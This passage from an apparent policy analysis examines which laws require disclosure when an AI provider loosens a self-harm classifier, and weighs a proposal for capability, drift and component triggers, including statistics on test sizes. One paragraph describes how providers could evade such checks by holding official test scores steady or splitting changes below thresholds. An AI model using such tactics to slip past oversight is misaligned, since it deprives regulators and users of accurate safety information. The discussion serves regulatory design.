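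| Product Liability Directive | No notice, but possible liability | The provider controls the update and may have to pay if the change makes the app defective and someone is hurt |
| FTC rules on deception | Only if a public statement is now misleading | An old claim about how well the app detects self-harm could be enough |

The clearest duty to tell anyone about the change comes from a consumer law written years before ChatGPT existed. It is doubtful that most subscribers could use that law to end their contracts, because Article 19 concerns harm to a customer's access or use, and most will find that the app works better. A subscriber who had relied on the interruptions during a crisis has a stronger case, but could bring it only after learning of the change.

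Small differences in the facts would change the table. If a user died and the provider learned that its model had been involved, the provider might have to report a serious incident to the AI Office within ten days under the Code. One death would not normally be a critical safety incident under the three state laws unless someone had tampered with the weights or the developer had lost control of the model. If the classifier dealt with biological weapons instead of self-harm, the state frameworks and the Code's Model Report would both matter. If the provider had retrained the model itself to interrupt less often, it would have to decide whether it had substantially modified a frontier model.

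### Replacing "substantial" with three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose to make such decisions less dependent on vague words. Their system has three triggers, each with its own duty:

- A capability trigger applies when a model's benchmark scores move beyond a set threshold, when its refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or when it gains a dangerous ability. The provider must then repeat its full safety evaluation.
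- A drift trigger applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift beyond a set distance. The provider must then update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the provider changes a prompt, classifier, router, tool, search component, tokenizer or computing budget. The provider must then log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

The loosened self-harm classifier would activate the component trigger at once, with no argument about whether the model had changed. It would probably not activate the drift trigger. If only 100 of 10,000 test prompts concerned self-harm, and the change affected five of those, 99.95% of the answers would be the same apart from ordinary variation. Whether it activated the capability trigger would depend on the threshold, because the share of dangerous conversations that the classifier caught fell from 98% to 96%.

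Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrative and leave others to set the numbers. Any number is somewhat arbitrary, but some are worse than others. Suppose the threshold is a two-point rise in the miss rate, and the provider tests an unchanged classifier, which misses 2% of dangerous conversations, on two fresh sets of 200. The miss rate will be at least two points higher on the second set about one time in ten, by chance alone. With 1,000 conversations in each set, this happens about once in a thousand comparisons. A rule therefore needs to specify the size of the test as well as the threshold. Even an imperfect public number would have an advantage over the present state laws, because everyone could see it and argue about it.

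The objection about compliance costs applies most strongly to the capability trigger, because a full safety evaluation can take weeks, whereas a log entry takes little work. The trigger also applies whether a change makes the product refuse more or less, so a provider that tightened a classifier to stop an attack might have to repeat the whole evaluation. Anthropic's August 2026 repair of Claude Fable 5's biology classifier, which greatly reduced diversions, would almost certainly have counted. It would be more sensible to let providers release urgent protections before testing them, and to require new tests only of what the changed component does.

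Providers could also game the thresholds. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a company might keep its scores steady on the official tests while its system changed in ways those tests didn't measure, and that rotating or secret tests would only reduce the problem. A company could also split one large change into several small ones, each just below the threshold. Comparing each version with the last fully evaluated one, rather than with the previous version, would prevent that.

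The component trigger avoids most of these difficulties because it has no threshold, but it would also apply to correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt. A regulator could let providers group trivial edits into a monthly entry. The regulator would still have to check that the entries were complete, since a dishonest provider could leave a change out.

New York may not need a new statute to ask large developers for a dated log of changes to classifiers and routers. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act lets the state's new AI office consider further reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. But because the act is about catastrophic risk, the office would have firmer grounds for requiring entries on a biology classifier than on one for self-harm.
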